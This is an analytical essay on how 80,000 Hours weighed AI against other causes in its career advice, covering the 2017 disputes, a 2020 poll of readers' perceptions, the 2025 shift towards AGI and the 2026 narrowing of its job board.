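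They also disagreed on substance. weeatquince expected to be less certain than Todd about how causes compared, and put more weight on epistemic humility, meaning taking seriously the chance that other thoughtful people are right. Schubert's paper cited 80,000 Hours' coaching as an example of an institution for allocating resources across causes. Even a well-informed reader in 2017 might therefore have expected something close to what weeatquince wanted, although such an institution could compare every cause and still send most people to one.

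### What breadth would cost, and what it might gain

Todd agreed that covering more causes would make the community more inclusive and perhaps larger. But it would also move effort to areas where he expected far less impact, which he said was probably the main reason for the strategy. Staff were also limited, with about 14 people across six priority areas, or about 2.3 per area.

Invented numbers can help test Todd's main reason. Suppose an hour spent on priority paths does ten times as much good as an hour spent on global health careers, and 80,000 Hours moves 10 of every 100 hours to global health. The total falls from 1,000 units to 910. To make up the loss, the change would have to make each of the other 90 hours 10 per cent more productive, perhaps by keeping people in the movement who later switch to a priority path. The gain needed would be about 6 per cent if the ratio between causes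 were two to one, and about 11 per cent if it were a hundred to one. So for a small shift, whether the gap between causes is large or enormous matters less than Todd suggested. More depends on whether breadth makes the rest of the work more productive, and neither side had figures for that.

The evidence that narrowness drove people away was anecdotal. In the anonymous interviews, one person said that some competent donors and active participants felt 80,000 Hours was for people "vastly more impressive than they are", and that this could push them away from effective altruism a little. That complaint is about elitism, and covering more causes would not necessarily fix it. Another interviewee asked for more guidance for people who weren't longtermists, arguing that even someone who cares overwhelmingly about the far future should want the movement to have a broad base. Many newcomers arrived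 through 80,000 Hours caring about global poverty or animals, and might change their minds later if nobody turned them away first.

Cotra's question about the organisation's successes also applies to these losses. Someone who left and blamed 80,000 Hours might have left anyway, or might never have heard of effective altruism without the organisation.

Todd preferred to have other groups give career advice on the causes they prioritised, and he noted that an animal advocacy careers organisation had recently launched. weeatquince thought a single central organisation with a broader remit would be clearer, and suggested that 80,000 Hours might lend its name to specialist groups it trusted. But advice on particular causes would not replace the site as an introduction to effective altruism. According to Todd, the latest EA survey showed that 80,000 Hours had become the most common way for people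 to find out about the movement and get involved. Another commenter, Peter Hurford, considered this the biggest problem, because nobody else seemed to be introducing people to the movement on any significant scale. Hurford thought 80,000 Hours could concentrate on the long-term future much more easily if there were other strong routes in.

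## Did readers misjudge how much 80,000 Hours prioritised AI?

In early 2020, Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours asked several highly engaged members of the EA community how important they thought AI was to the organisation, compared with other longtermist priorities. He then asked staff for their own views. The members overestimated by a factor of two to five how much 80,000 Hours valued AI careers relative to other longtermist careers. They also overestimated, by a factor of about two, the share of the community's labour that it wanted to go to AI.

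80,000 Hours concluded that from about 2017 to 2019 it had given the impression of focusing on AI to the exclusion of other promising longtermist work. It listed this as a mistake in its November 2020 review, written a year after the 2019 one.

An error of this size could change someone's career. Suppose staff think a typical AI safety career does 1.5 times as much good as a typical biosecurity career, and Priya would be three times as good at biosecurity as at AI safety. On the staff's view, she would do twice as much good in biosecurity. But if she overestimates their figure by a factor of four and takes it to be 6, she will conclude that she would do twice as much good in AI safety.

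However, the poll is weak evidence about readers in general. 80,000 Hours did not publish the questions or say how many people Mayer asked. The respondents were highly engaged in the community, so they may have got their impression from each other as much as from the website. Mayer also compared AI only with other longtermist priorities, so the poll doesn't show whether critics were right that 80,000 Hours neglected global health and animal welfare. The question about labour covered the whole community, but AI's share doesn't show which causes should get the rest.

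Readers also had to infer the staff's views from what 80,000 Hours published, which Lempel had already admitted leaned heavily towards AI. They could therefore have misjudged those views even if they were right about how much it published on AI.

### The comparison with EA leaders

80,000 Hours did not publish the staff's answers, but said its views were reasonably close to the average response from the 2019 EA Leaders Forum. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran this invitation-only event, whose organisers had asked invitees what percentage of the movement's resources should go to each cause over the next five years. The 33 people who filled in the survey gave, on average, about 54 per cent to long-term causes, 24 per cent to near-term causes such as global health and farm animal welfare, and 20 per cent to building the community and researching priorities. A commenter on the *EA Leaders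 Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis* put AI's share at about 30 per cent.

The people Mayer polled thought 80,000 Hours wanted about 60 per cent of effective altruists to work on AI, which is more than the leaders gave to all long-term causes together. If 80,000 Hours actually wanted about 30 per cent, the share the leaders gave to AI, the estimate was about double the true figure. The comparison is rough, because the leaders were dividing up money and influence as well as labour. But it suggests that staff could consider AI the top priority and still want most effective altruists to work on something else.

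The match with the leaders' average shows that 80,000 Hours was typical of its own circle, but that average is a poor guide to what the right share would have been. Three of the 33 respondents worked at 80,000 Hours, which had helped compile the survey. One of the people who ran the survey said in the comments that the event skewed longtermist and that he wouldn't give much weight to the figures on causes, since most participants had probably answered very quickly. Another commenter noted that groups focused on global poverty were largely missing. In 2024, a commenter on *How are resources in EA allocated across issues* wrote that treating the leaders' opinions as the ideal allocation "hasn't really aged well".

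### Correcting the impression without reversing it

One remedy was to air doubts about AI on the podcast. In July 2020, 80,000 Hours released an interview of more than two and a half hours with Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who scrutinised the classic arguments for AI risk. According to the episode's description, these arguments had motivated millions of dollars in donations and many career changes.

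80,000 Hours also gave more prominence to other work. In *Consider a wider range of jobs, paths and problems* (2020), Robert Wiblin, who ran the podcast, argued that many people who wanted to improve the long-term future were too focused on a handful of organisations. He thought one reason might be that 80,000 Hours had talked about them more. He publicised new lists of 17 problems and 13 career paths, most of them compiled by his colleague Arden Koehler. The lists included voting reform, space governance, journalism and becoming a specialist on Russia or India. His counts of longtermist vacancies on the job board add up to 374, of which 131, or 35 per cent, were in AI. That is much closer to the leaders' 30 per cent than to the 60 per cent that readers apparently expected.

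The entries on the lists were brief, and 80,000 Hours knew little about some of the careers. A commenter, Luis Mota, said he could more easily find material on why to take a career path than on how to do it, and asked for more guidance on planning. Todd (2020) released something close to this in December. *A new, cause-general career planning process* is a long article and worksheet that takes readers from broad questions to their next steps.

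Benjamin Todd had the same problem in mind with the planning process, although 80,000 Hours did not list it among its fixes for the mistake. He wrote that people often thought 80,000 Hours wanted everyone to work on AI safety as quickly as possible, and that some readers felt guilty because they lacked the mathematical skills for it. The process was also more useful than the lists to people who rejected longtermism, because it did not depend on which cause they chose.

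80,000 Hours considered a more direct remedy, a blog post saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI, but feared that readers would overcorrect and conclude that AI safety was unimportant. AI safety was still the organisation's top priority.

80,000 Hours had already had this problem with earning to give, which means taking a high-paying job to donate. It had promoted the idea heavily when it launched, and many people came to think it recommended little else. 80,000 Hours (2015) tried to correct this by announcing that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. Four staff members had said the right proportion of altruistic graduates was between 10 and 20 per cent. 80,000 Hours also warned in the post that, outside effective altruism, far too few altruistic people seriously considered earning to give. But when it later explained its caution about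 AI, it recalled that a post of this kind had "created a much stronger meme than we intended".

This is a good reason to avoid a slogan, but a weaker reason to avoid giving a number. If staff wanted roughly 30 per cent of the community's labour to go to AI, they could have said so. Readers would then have understood that AI was a very large priority and that most people should still do something else.

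In July 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote on its mistakes page that its recent content had probably underemphasised how highly it prioritised AI. It did not cite a second poll, so this was the staff's own judgement. The remedies may have overcorrected, or staff may have become more worried about AI while their older content stayed the same.

### The 2025 decision to focus on AGI

In March 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025) explained why the organisation was now concentrating on AGI. 80,000 Hours thought AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also saw a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms were in place. It had ranked AI first since 2016, and said it didn't have enough staff to both cover AI safety well and keep producing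 new material on other causes.

Its evidence on timing included a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of when AGI would arrive. Cody Fenwick, a staff member, said the forecast had moved from around 2056–2058 in March 2022 to 2030. David Mathers, a commenter, objected that the question defined AGI as something much weaker than the ability to replace any human knowledge worker. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved.

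The change was largest for the podcast and the website. Luisa Rodriguez, who worked on the podcast, said only about 12 of its 38 main episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, and that the team now aimed for around 80 per cent. The web team planned to stop writing new material on other subjects but keep the old articles online. Advisers had already prioritised people interested in AI, and headhunting had always focused on AI because of limited capacity.

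80,000 Hours called its goal of doing the most good "cause-impartial" in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the version of the announcement on its own site. The organisation was describing cause neutrality, since it had chosen AI by expected impact and planned to do much less for people working on other causes.

### What critics feared losing

One commenter, Rockwell, was excited by the new direction but wanted 80,000 Hours to pursue it under another name and leave the established brand to an organisation that covered many causes. Rockwell argued that even if transformative AI (AI that would radically change the world) was only five years away, specialists in nuclear and biological risks needed to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast.

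Fenwick largely agreed about the specialists, and said their work fit the new strategy if it helped the world handle AI. Staff had considered a separate AI website and might still build one. But they also had to decide how to use their existing time, site and connections, and they felt the site did not convey how urgent AI was. When someone else suggested spinning out the work on other causes, Fenwick answered that there was no separate part to spin out. 80,000 Hours could still have given its name to a new team, but another commenter, calebp, thought that would create a very different organisation under the same brand.

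Some critics shared 80,000 Hours' concern about AI. One commenter, zdgroff, worked on AI full-time and was mostly persuaded by longtermism, but thought a central organisation that attracted people through a general interest in doing good should not commit to one cause. He cited survey data in which about 30 per cent of effective altruists said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause.

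Koehler, who ran the web programme, accepted that the audience might shrink. She hoped that a more urgent message would reach new people, including older ones, and argued that the shift could still do more good overall because careers differ so much in impact. The 30 per cent figure probably overstates the loss, since it includes people whose top cause is AI. Some of the others might also have found the movement by another route. If 80,000 Hours lost 30 per cent of its audience, and those people were as valuable as the rest, the remaining audience would have to do about 43 per cent more good to make up for it.

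Nick Laing, another commenter, was upset that the announcement hardly acknowledged the downsides for people working on other causes. Bowerman apologised but said 80,000 Hours aimed to help with the most urgent global problems, not to recruit for effective altruism. Laing replied that, whatever its aim, it played an enormous role in bringing people into the movement. Koehler, who had reviewed the post before publication, wished she had done more to show that staff understood the trade-offs.

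Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said his student group asked everyone who finished its introductory programme to sign up for advice from 80,000 Hours. He and other organisers were already uncomfortable doing this because of the emphasis on AI, and he now expected them to stop. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours, hoped the new openness would at least let people decide whether they wanted to hear the case for AI. This openness deals with the misunderstanding Mayer found in 2020, but students who want advice on another cause still have to go elsewhere.

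The Centre for Effective Altruism said it would keep supporting a movement bigger than any one cause, but its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, doubted that the Centre was currently the right place for a cause-neutral job board and careers advice. Other commenters recommended Probably Good for general advice and Animal Advocacy Careers for work on animal welfare, though both were much smaller than 80,000 Hours.

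People also questioned how 80,000 Hours had made its decision and how it would test it. In *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a newcomer to the movement thought the change might be justified but was wary of the lack of transparency and community input. The commenter JWS wanted the podcast to invite more well-informed sceptics, roughly as it had done with Garfinkel in 2020. Another commenter, Håkon Harnes, asked what would happen to the organisation's reputation if AI progress levelled off. Koehler replied that slow progress would probably be worse for 80,000 Hours' impact but better for the world.

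### The position in 2026

Staff have become more confident since then. 80,000 Hours (2026) says its strategy focuses on "existential-scale issues" arising from advanced AI, such as power-seeking systems, extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks. It considers these the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It calls itself cause-neutral because it would change its priorities if it stopped believing this. The 2019 complaint about a single, narrow focus is now much more accurate, although the focus covers more than AI safety research.

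80,000 Hours still gives some general advice. The new edition of its career guide, planned for release in May 2026, keeps the emphasis on finding a fulfilling, high-impact career and adds two chapters on AI. In a podcast interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd discussed scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, partly because a new graduate has much less influence today than a senior government official.

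80,000 Hours' job board had remained broader than its other programmes, but in July it narrowed too. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager announced that it would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. He said AI progress that year had been faster than he expected, and he now considered a plateau very unlikely. He acknowledged that he could be wrong. The board now links more prominently to other boards that list such jobs.

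He also expected to lose few users. Since the 2025 announcement, about 88 per cent of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, 4 per cent on a balance of the two, and 8 per cent only or mostly on other jobs. This suggests most existing users will hardly notice the change, but the figures don't measure how many potential users it might put off. Romain Barbe commented on the 2025 announcement that he had discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours' general career advice. He was fairly sure he would have skipped a site specifically about AI, yet the largest part of his donations later went to AI.

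The job board still lists junior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, mainly because they can build skills that people might later use in work on AI. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the employers value these jobs for other reasons, and promised to make its own view clearer on the board. A graduate applying to a malaria charity, for example, should then be able to see that 80,000 Hours hopes she will eventually move to work on AI.
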